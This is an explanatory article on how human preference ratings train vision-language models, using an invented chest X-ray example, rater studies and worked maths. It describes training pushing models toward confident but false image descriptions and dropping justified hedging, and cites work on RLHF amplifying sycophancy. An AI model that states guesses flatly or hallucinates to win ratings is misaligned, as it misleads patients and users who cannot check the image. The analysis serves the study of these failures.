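# Human raters rewarding fluent descriptions of images they cannot read

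## How people's ratings train models that describe images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, such as a caption for a photograph, an answer about a chart or a draft report on a scan. Developers first train the model on large collections of images and text. Many then use preference training, in which people called raters compare the model's outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that the raters, or an automatic stand-in for them, choose. Researchers developed this method on text models and applied it to vision-language models in 2023. It relies on raters being able to tell from the image which description is right, which they can do for a picture of a dog on a sofa but often can't for an X-ray, a micrograph or an engineering diagram.

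In an invented example, a chest X-ray shows a small pleural effusion, a collection of fluid around the left lung. The only visible sign is that the costophrenic angle, the lung's lower outer corner, looks rounded instead of sharp. A model writes two descriptions. One reads: "There is dense consolidation in the right lower lobe with air bronchograms, diagnostic of lobar pneumonia. Both costophrenic angles are sharp." The other reads: "The left costophrenic angle looks blunted, which may mean a small pleural effusion. The lungs look clear." Both sentences of the pneumonia description are false, but they sound like a specialist wrote them. The effusion description is true, but plain and a little hesitant. A rater with no radiology training sees the X-ray and both descriptions and has to pick the better one.

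### From a choice to a trained model

A language model generates text by sampling each next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, so the same image and question can produce quite different descriptions on different runs. The developer samples two descriptions and shows them to a rater, who chooses between them. Some developers ask raters for more than this choice. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes raters who compare several answers on a five-point scale and also pick the one that would need the least editing to correct.

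People cannot rate every output that training will generate, so the developer next fits a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write $x$ for the image and question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two descriptions, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

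Only the gap between the two scores matters. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If seven raters in ten prefer the false pneumonia description, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, in its favour. The formula has no term for truth, so truth can affect the scores only through the raters' choices. Raters who choose at random pull the gap towards zero, which wastes data without favouring either description. A bias that raters share moves the gap in one direction, and adding more raters with that bias will not cancel it out.

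In the last step the developer optimises the vision-language model itself. The model writes descriptions, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever scores well. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are least trustworthy on text unlike anything the raters saw. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model at the start, the quantity to maximise is

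$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that change is penalized. The optimal model gives each description its original probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the model initially wrote the two X-ray descriptions equally often, then with a gap of 0.85 and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the optimal model would write the pneumonia description about five times as often as the other. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the ratio would be nearly 5,000 to one. A modest majority among raters can therefore become near-certainty in a model, although real training stops short of the exact optimum.

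Direct preference optimisation rearranges that solution to express the score gap between two descriptions in terms of how much training has changed the model's probability of producing each one. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula lets a developer train the vision-language model directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model.

Some comparisons come from models instead of people. For questions with a known right answer, the Seed1.5-VL team had existing vision-language models check each response against that answer. Correct, well-formatted responses ranked highest, then wrong ones in the proper format, then wrong ones in the wrong format. An open-ended description of an X-ray has no answer key unless a specialist writes one. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project to build preference data for vision-language models, relied on people to rank the answers, then used OpenAI's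 GPT-4o to expand their notes into fuller explanations. Its reward model learns to write a critique of an answer before scoring it, which gives it more to learn from than a ranking alone. But if a rater's reason was mistaken, the expanded explanation is likely to repeat the mistake at greater length.

### Three reasons a rater cannot check a claim

Raters fail to check a description for different reasons, and hiring better-qualified raters, the obvious remedy, fully addresses only one of them.

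In the X-ray pair, the problem is the rater's lack of training. The screen shows a clear right lung and a rounded left corner, which is enough to reject the pneumonia description. An untrained rater sees the same grey shapes as a radiologist but doesn't know which ones matter. Having a radiologist rate the same file mostly solves the problem.

Even a pathologist may be unable to check a description of a micrograph if the rating conditions are poor. To check a claim that few cells in a tissue slide are dividing, a pathologist zooms in and moves across the slide. A digital scan of a whole slide can be 100,000 pixels wide, with a cell nucleus taking up perhaps 40 of them. If the scan is shrunk to fit a rating page 2,000 pixels wide, the nucleus is smaller than a single pixel and nobody can check the claim. Too little time can also prevent checking. According to a 2023 Bloomberg report quoted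 by OSnews, Google contractors had as little as three minutes to audit a text answer, on subjects that included medication doses. Searching a large slide would take longer.

Sometimes an image does not contain the evidence needed to check its description. Suppose a wiring diagram shows a relay without a rating, and a description says the relay trips at ten amps. The figure may be right or invented, and only the manufacturer's data sheet can settle it. An electrical engineer with unlimited time and a perfect screen could usefully point out that the diagram does not support the claim, but could not say whether the claim is true. X-rays have the same problem. Checking "the effusion is new" requires an earlier image, and a side view can reveal fluid that the frontal view hides. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) asked radiologists to check 332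 chest X-ray cases for a set list of conditions. Apparently with this problem in mind, it gave them clinical notes and different views of the chest, and let them answer "unsure". Raters who must choose between two descriptions of one image usually have no notes, extra views or "unsure" option.

### Who the raters are

Many raters are crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks through an online platform; *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls them the typical case. Developers have not always selected them for accuracy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic picked crowdworkers for its 2022 work on text models mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations. The company banned a few who supplied very poor data but otherwise did not filter on agreement or label quality, hoping that a varied crowd would make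 up for lighter checking. Crowds average out independent errors, but not an error that raters share, as when ten people all find the pneumonia description more professional.

Crowdworkers can judge descriptions of ordinary pictures reasonably well, or at least consistently. For *LPOI* (2025), a study of a new preference-training method, three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged which of two answers about an image was more accurate, over 80 image-question pairs showing everyday scenes. Their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The study used these judgements to evaluate the finished model, not to train it. High agreement on an X-ray would be harder to interpret, since people who share a bias also agree.

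Contractors do longer-term work under a company's written guidelines. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) found that hundreds of them read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of replies. Under their instructions, they judge accuracy together with whether the style is clear, natural and suitably warm. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Its system card for the model Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers it engages through data-work platforms. In a second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reported that some OpenAI projects had more than ten thousand contractors, and that several people had lost their jobs for letting an AI system do the rating. One contractor who had worked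 for various AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one.

Companies also hire specialists. The San Francisco firm Mercor, which supplies some of OpenAI's contractors, pays doctors and lawyers to train AI, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of preferences over text, required a relevant degree from anyone rating science and mathematics answers and took three to five independent judgements on each. But "expert" covers a wide range once images come in:

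| Project | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| *MM-RLHF* | Over 50 annotators, with support from 8 experts in multimodal research | Answers about images, to train a reward model |
| *Med-RewardBench* (2025) | 3 general practitioners with 4–5 years' experience | Answers to medical questions, to test reward models |
| *M2-Verify* (2026) | 92 "domain experts" from the crowdwork platform Prolific | Scientific claims and explanations, to build a benchmark |

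The eight experts on *MM-RLHF* know about models that process images, but reading an X-ray is a different skill. General practitioners see plenty of radiology reports, but many would want a radiologist's opinion on a subtle effusion. *M2-Verify* required only a graduate degree in medicine, nursing or health sciences for its medical group, which was paid an average of $14 an hour. That was also the lowest rate for Google's chatbot raters in the 2023 Bloomberg report, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. Radiologists are harder to recruit, and the chest X-ray project enrolled four, only two of whom contributed more than five annotations.

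The largest group of raters is ordinary users, who did not sign up to rate anything. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies to choose between, and it has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI disclosed that its update of 25 April 2025 added the thumbs data as an extra reward signal in training. A patient who uploads an X-ray and presses thumbs-up is usually using the model because no one at home can read the image.

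Outsiders cannot work out how often a specialist image reaches someone able to read it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on preference training, notes that the industry is too closed for anyone to check how a company's published aims for a model translate into instructions for its raters. Academic papers are more open, though often incomplete. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the annotators' level of expertise for 86.5% of tasks but mentioned training for only 18.7%.

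The 86.5% figure probably makes reporting look better than it is, because it seems to include tasks that the auditors classed as needing no special knowledge, where there was nothing to report. The level of expertise was also hard to determine from the papers' wording, and two people coding the same task independently agreed on it only 52.1% of the time. Papers that use human judgement to evaluate a model are more likely than those that use it to build a dataset to leave out how they recruited and trained the judges.

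### Google's instruction to Gemini contractors

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a change to the internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose staff evaluate answers from Google's Gemini models. Under the old guidelines, contractors were to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of someone with no scientific background being given a narrow cardiology question. The new wording, as quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of it was missing, or if it contained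 harmful material that needed special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better able to judge it.

Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were supposed to judge only what they understood.

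If that is right, the rule concerned evaluation and is not evidence that Google trained Gemini on uninformed choices. The reply does not cover how such measurements influence which version of a model the company releases, which is another, slower way ratings can affect what users get. Much also depends on what Google does with the contractor's note. A layperson's view of the formatting does no harm if Google scores formatting separately from accuracy. If Google combines the two scores, the overall score for the X-ray pair would mostly reflect how well each description reads.

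## What raters go by when they cannot check the image

A rater who can't check a description against the image has to judge it on other grounds. Experiments on people from crowdworkers to radiologists suggest that raters go by a confident tone, plenty of detail, readable prose and, at times, who appears to have written the text. Only one of the four main experiments collected quality scores of the kind developers train on. The other three mostly measured whether people trusted or followed what they read, which is related to picking the better of two descriptions but is a different task. Two of the four used text alone, and none of the researchers trained a model on the judgements they gathered.

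### Crowdworkers and a confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of text answers and counted the errors that crowdworkers noticed. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers added a hidden instruction to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" for some answers, "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for others, and neither for a baseline set. One group of crowdworkers ticked which kinds of error each answer contained, a second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. They excluded refusals, which the cautious instruction made far more common.

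| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

An inconsistency here means that the answer misstates something in the request, such as a figure in the article it is meant to summarise.

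The assertive answers were the least accurate by the researchers' count and the cautious ones the most accurate, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers ranked them in the opposite order. Dividing the crowdworkers' figure for factual errors by the researchers' gives a rough detection rate, the probability that a rater recognizes a false description as false. The rate is about 57% for cautious answers, 21% for the baseline and 9% for assertive ones. These rates are too high if the crowdworkers marked some correct answers as wrong. They may also be too low, because the researchers combined several people's marks by majority, so an error that only one person in four caught would not count. Neither problem seems big enough to explain a sixfold difference between cautious and assertive answers.

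These crowdworkers, who were paid 60 pence per pair of answers, could have checked the answers but mostly didn't. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they could find inconsistencies by comparing each answer with the request on the same screen. They missed inconsistencies about as often as factual errors. An untrained rater cannot check a description of an X-ray. Tone probably affects those ratings more, unless people who know they can't read an X-ray become warier of anyone who sounds sure.

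Part of the effect seems to come from a good overall impression of the answer. Anyone who reads an answer to the end can spot repetition, yet crowdworkers marked it in only 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. In an earlier part of the study, the team showed some answers under the wrong request as an attention check. This did not change whether the facts in those answers were true, but crowdworkers marked more of them as wrong. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick view of an answer and let it influence each specific judgement. If so, giving Google's contractors a separate box for accuracy on the rating form would not guarantee that they judged accuracy separately.

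Technical language mattered less than tone. The researchers also had the models write either with long words and technical terms or as if to a child. This did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked (4.4% and 5.1%), although the technical answers contained fewer errors by the researchers' own count. In the X-ray pair, the words "diagnostic of" may therefore do more to make the false pneumonia description convincing than "air bronchograms" does. That inference may deserve little weight, because the topics were news, shopping and household tasks, where jargon carries little prestige.

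More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores. The correlation was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, although this may be partly because good answers strike people as more assertive. When the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's score, refusing the request had the largest effect, and factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects.

### Lay readers and medical answers

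In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied medical answers, which most people can't judge. They took 150 medical questions with doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and 56% were classed as high-accuracy and the rest as low-accuracy. In each of three experiments, about 100 participants each read ten questions with one answer per question, drawn from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

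In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, participants were not told the source, and judged whether each answer was valid and how much they trusted it. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. Average trust out of 5 was 4.26 for the high-accuracy AI answers, 4.06 for the low-accuracy ones and 3.85 for the doctors'. On both measures, the high-accuracy AI answers scored higher than the doctors' by a statistically significant margin, while the low-accuracy ones scored about the same as the doctors'.

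This result may have come about because readers who couldn't judge the medicine took clear writing as a sign of sound advice. A bold tone doesn't explain it, since several of the AI answers that the paper prints as examples begin by admitting that there is no definitive answer. But they are tidy and grammatical, while the doctors' replies look hurried and contain typing errors. Participants said they understood the AI answers better (4.58 and 4.48 out of 5, against 3.97 for the doctors'), even though the three groups of answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula.

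The 87% figure probably overstates how badly they did. Each physician had marked whether an answer was accurate with "yes", "maybe" or "no", and an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" was classed as low-accuracy. The physicians also knew that they were grading AI output. Shekar and colleagues later compared three of them with six others who did not know the source. The three rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors', while the six saw no significant difference. The comparison was small and involved different people, but it suggests that some "low-accuracy" answers were better than their grade, and that physicians who can judge the content still let the source affect their rating.

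Labels had less effect on lay readers. In the third experiment, participants saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI. The doctor label increased trust in high-accuracy AI answers but not in low-accuracy ones.

### Doctors and students looking at the X-ray

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom had been trained to read them but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time, as judged by three experienced radiologists.

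The suggestions came alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map, or with both, and each version was used for 20 X-rays. A heat map colours the regions of the X-ray that most influenced the system's output. The explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they read like a radiologist's writing. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier produced every suggestion.

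Raters liked the written explanations best. When they ranked the four versions from best to worst, text alone had an average rank of 1.85, text with a heat map 2.05, no explanation 2.98 and the heat map alone 3.11. They also judged the heat-map version to be 17% less accurate on average than the text version, although all four were equally accurate.

When the suggestion was wrong, participants' accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with text and heat map together, and 6.2 points lower than with the heat map alone. The risk was greatest when the explanation was mostly correct and only the suggested finding was wrong. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the system than when they had no explanation. A description of an X-ray can mislead in the same way, because several true remarks about the heart and ribs can make a false diagnosis more believable.

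The same readiness to agree helped when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, people reading text alone did 6.6 points better than those with a heat map. Over all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four versions. The written explanations made participants somewhat more likely to agree with the suggestion, whether or not it was right (67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% for the other versions). Many of the individual differences are only just statistically significant, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

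The ranking is the part of this study most like preference training, because people were asked which output they preferred. They ranked text alone narrowly above text with a heat map, so a developer who followed the ranking would choose text alone. Yet when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion, participants did 7.1 points better with text and a heat map than with text alone.

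### Radiologists

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists, who are trained to read chest X-rays, with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at them but have less training. Everyone reviewed the same eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short patient history and a piece of diagnostic advice. For each participant, the advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, chosen at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the quality of the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

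| Measure | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in quality rating when the advice was wrong | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Fall in quality rating when the label said AI | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Fall in diagnostic accuracy when the advice was wrong | 40.1 points | 37.5 points |
| Wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

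Expertise clearly improved the ratings. Radiologists lowered their ratings for wrong advice by two and a half times as much as the other physicians did. Expertise did far less to protect their diagnoses, which wrong advice harmed almost equally in the two groups. A study that measures only whether people follow bad advice could therefore underestimate how useful radiologists would be as raters, because preference training uses their ratings of the text, not their diagnoses.

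The 27.5% of radiologists who followed every piece of wrong advice had each received only two, so they are weak evidence of a gullible minority that a developer could screen out. The percentages in the table imply that radiologists got about half of the wrong-advice cases right, and the other physicians about 38%. If everyone within a group had the same chance of being right on every case, about 25% of the radiologists and 39% of the others would get both wrong. The actual figures are barely higher. The study also had no group without advice, so some physicians may have missed these findings unaided.

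Labeling advice as AI-generated lowered radiologists' ratings about half as much as the advice being wrong did, although the label had nothing to do with the content. This bias may matter little in preference training, because raters usually compare two outputs that they know came from AI, and a penalty that applies equally to both cancels out. The bias may also be unstable. In a similar experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, the label had no significant effect on either group's ratings.

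In that second experiment, some of the advice came with marks on the X-ray showing where to look. With the marks, the non-radiologists' diagnostic accuracy rose by 5.7 points and their rating of the advice by 0.24 on a seven-point scale. The radiologists' gains were smaller and not statistically significant. Marks seem to help people who don't know which grey shapes matter. All the advice was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mark in the wrong place would have been equally persuasive.

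In the second experiment, ratings of correct advice still varied with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points after allowing for differences between physicians and between cases. Suppose the ratings in the 2021 experiment were equally noisy, and a physician rated one right and one wrong piece of advice on the same X-ray. The right advice would get the higher rating about 62% of the time with the 0.40-point drop for wrong advice among other physicians, and about 79% of the time with the 1.00-point drop among radiologists. By this rough estimate, a radiologist's choice would be much more informative than another physician's, but would still be wrong about one time in five.

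In the 2021 experiment, radiologists did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice on two X-rays whose abnormalities lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that readers are known to overlook. Physicians also saw the advice before forming their own view, and Gaube and colleagues suggest this may have anchored them to it, so that they looked for features that fitted. A radiologist hired to compare two model-written descriptions could do the same, unless the developer asks for an independent reading of the image first.

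### People who cannot see the image

Blind and low-vision people use apps that describe photographs aloud. However much they know about the subject, they can't compare the description with the picture, so they are the extreme case of a rater who cannot check. But the 26 blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) had other ways to judge the apps. They tested them on familiar things, relied on their other senses, asked sighted people and ran a second app. A rater looking at an X-ray on a web page can do very little of this.

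Checking is hard even with the object in hand. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, sent 15 groceries to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people, who photographed each item twice with a recognition app and judged whether the app had named it correctly. The app was right 76% of the time. Participants caught 49% of its errors on average and accepted the rest, and they did no better in the second round. They rejected a correct name less than 4% of the time. Some products, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, feel the same. In interviews about the apps they already used, participants often said that they never verified the output.

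*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to preference training because its participants ranked competing answers. Twenty blind or low-vision people and twenty sighted people judged long answers to questions blind people asked about their own everyday photos. The answers came from human describers, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini. Blind raters found answers from all three sources plausible, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1. Sighted raters who could see the photos marked Gemini down for incorrect information.

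In interviews, the blind raters said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and that expressions of uncertainty made it seem less so. But uncertainty was often the right response, because more than a third of the questions in the full collection were unanswerable, often because the photo was blurred or didn't show the object. Gemini responded that it couldn't answer in 14% of those cases, compared with 59% for GPT-4V and 56% for the human describers. The blind raters still trusted Gemini's short, unhedged answers, but every group ranked GPT-4V and the human describers above it, often because their answers gave more information. When an answer was both detailed and hedged, the detail seems to have helped its ranking more than the hedging hurt it.

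Sighted people who rated the answers without seeing the photos were more sceptical of incorrect answers than blind raters were. Blind users' judgements may therefore exaggerate how easily a sighted rater would accept a false description of an X-ray. However, the photos showed everyday scenes, where common sense helps, and most people have little common-sense knowledge of lungs.

Detail and hedging were again among the cues raters used in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025), which asked 15 blind or low-vision people to point out unreliable claims. The study deliberately used difficult images, including poor photos, images that models find hard to interpret, and images that call for subjective judgment. Given a single description, participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims and rated its reliability at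 5.78 out of 7. Before the task, they had rated AI descriptions in general at only 4.56, so their general caution did not carry over to the description in front of them. They flagged nearly five times as many claims when given a combined account of several descriptions to compare.

Participants flagged 24 claims in single descriptions. They said they doubted 13 of them for lack of detail and 5 for suggestive or uncertain wording. Someone using those two cues on the X-ray pair would mark down the true description, because it is plainer and more hesitant than the other.

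In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) put sighted people in a similar position. Participants read a question about a hidden photo, a model's answer and its explanation, then decided whether the answer was right. In one example, a model says that a photo was taken at noon and cites the shadows and a clock on a building, which sounds reasonable to anyone who can't see the clock. On one set of everyday photos, showing participants a score based partly on an automatic check of the explanation against the photo raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut their acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. Participants evidently used information about the image when they had it, so carelessness doesn't fully explain their mistakes.

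People may be less likely to suspect a system's later errors if it has done well on easy tasks. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people kept a diary of 551 uses of an app built on GPT-4o. Its initial descriptions of their photos averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22% of the follow-up questions led to hallucinations, statements that the image does not support. Trust and satisfaction were still high. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier work in which blind people who accepted a recogniser's output were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right.

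Some users who notice an error blame themselves. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) were wary of trusting an app about medicine, but they often blamed its low-stakes errors on their own camera angle or lighting. Users who think they took a bad photo have little reason to press thumbs-down, so the developer may never learn about the error.

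## How unchecked ratings become a reward for confidence

When raters judge descriptions by tone, the damage depends on which descriptions they compare. Suppose two descriptions of an X-ray sound equally confident, but only one is true. A rater who can't read the image picks more or less at random, which adds noise to the ratings. If the false description sounds more confident, that rater and others who can't read the image tend to prefer it, which adds bias.

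### Noise and bias

Raters who miss most errors can still train a truthful model, as long as they notice some errors and the descriptions don't differ in tone. Suppose they recognise a false description 30% of the time and otherwise choose at random. The false description then wins 35% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.62 lower than the true one. Training amplifies that gap. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, a model that initially wrote the false description 20% of the time would end up writing it about 0.05% of the time.

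If raters notice nothing, the gap should be zero, and any other value is sampling error. With 100 comparisons of one pair, the typical error is about 0.2, and with 10,000 it is about 0.02. A biased group that chooses the false description 56% of the time produces a gap of 0.24, and collecting more comparisons measures that gap more precisely without reducing it.

Experiments on text fit the first half of this account. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on labels with increasing amounts of random error. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random and 76% with half of them random. It fell to 53%, close to guessing, only when every label was random. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated rating errors for a system that combines scores from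 several AI judges. Random variation harmed the system's performance less than raters who consistently scored too high or too low. Neither study simulated raters who all favored confident prose.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging ratings can fail to remove a bias raters share, even when each rater works alone. Their hypothesis that stressful working conditions change what raters reward is untested, but the argument about averaging applies to anything that persistently pushes raters in the same direction, including a lack of radiology training.

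In existing text data, the lean toward confidence shows up mainly as a penalty on hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found hedging phrases in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones across four public preference datasets. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm sure" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters weren't rewarding emphasis. A reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the X-ray pair, "which may mean" could therefore hurt the effusion description more than "diagnostic of" helps the pneumonia description.

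In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same penalty in five text reward models, most of them close to the best available. A good reward model should prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one. All five preferred the plain wrong answer. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. The questions covered mathematics and general knowledge and had known answers, so the models penalized hedged correct answers even where someone could have checked them.

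### The X-ray pair in numbers

A small calculation shows how a modest lean can take over a model. The numbers are invented. A rater recognises the false pneumonia description with probability $d$, the detection rate, and then chooses the effusion description. If the rater notices nothing, they choose the more confident description with probability $f$. The false description therefore wins with probability

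$$p = (1-d)f$$

If the detection rate $d$ is 0.3 and $f$ is 0.8, then $p$ is 0.56, and the learned gap is $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, about 0.24, in favour of the false description. If the model initially wrote the false description 20% of the time, the odds were one to four. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the optimal model multiplies those odds by $e^{0.24/0.1}$, about 11, and writes the false description about 74% of the time. If $d$ were 0.5 instead, it would write the false description about 0.4% of the time.

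| Detection rate | False description wins | Score gap | Final share, penalty 0.5 | Final share, penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | +0.94 | 62% | 99.97% |
| 0.2 | 64% | +0.58 | 44% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 56% | +0.24 | 29% | 74% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 48% | −0.08 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.41 | 10% | 0.4% |

Training favours the false description whenever $p$ exceeds one half. Setting $(1-d)f = 1/2$ and solving for $d$ gives the break-even detection rate:

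$$d^* = 1 - \frac{1}{2f}$$

For $f = 0.8$, the break-even rate is 0.375. Raters with a weaker preference for confidence, at $f = 0.6$, need to catch only one false description in six. Even if raters always choose the confident description when they notice no error, the break-even rate is 0.5, so in this simple model raters who catch more than half of the errors always push towards the truth.

The switch is sharp because training multiplies the odds of the false description by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. At a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, so odds of 1.27 give a multiplier of 11 and odds of 0.67 give 0.017. Near the break-even point, each percentage point of detection changes the final odds by a factor of about 1.4, so a drop in detection from 40% to 35% raises the share of false descriptions from 10% to 36%. At a penalty strength of 0.5, the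 exponent is only 2 and the switch is much more gradual. The detection rate $f$ for Hosking's crowdworkers was above the break-even value of 0.375 for cautious text answers and far below it for assertive ones, but nobody knows its value for X-rays.

These raters would most prefer a description that is both confident and true. Suppose they compare a flat, true statement that there is a small left effusion with a tentative, false suggestion of pneumonia. The true one wins $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8$, or 86%, of comparisons, a gap of 1.82. Splitting the two gaps by tone and truth gives about 1.03 for sounding confident and 0.79 for being right. A model that reads X-rays well can gain both, but one that can't find the effusion can still gain the 1.03 by stating its guess flatly. Even a model that detects the blunted angle would gain by dropping "may", although the word is justified because scarring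 can also blunt the angle.

### When training amplifies an error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition for an unwanted behaviour to become more common. They studied models that endorse a user's false belief, but the algebra applies to any behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't. Let $q$ be the behaviour's initial share, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among outputs with and without it. Then training changes the share by

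$$\frac{q(1-q)(m_1 - m_0)}{q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0}$$

The behaviour spreads exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $q(1-q)$ limits the damage in a model that already reads the image well. With the gap of 0.24 and a penalty strength of 0.1, a false description that starts at 1% rises to about 10%, and one that starts at 0.1% rises to about 1%.

The exponential also means that training amplifies the errors raters miss. Suppose ten equally common false descriptions of the X-ray make up 20% of the model's output. Nine are plausible and beat the true description 56% of the time. The tenth mentions a broken leg, and raters reject it 99 times in 100. The ten score an average of 0.24 below the true description, so very light training would make false descriptions slightly rarer. But with a penalty strength of 0.1, the broken leg disappears, the nine plausible errors multiply, and the false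 share rises to about 71%. A developer who saw only that raters scored false descriptions lower on average would expect that share to fall.

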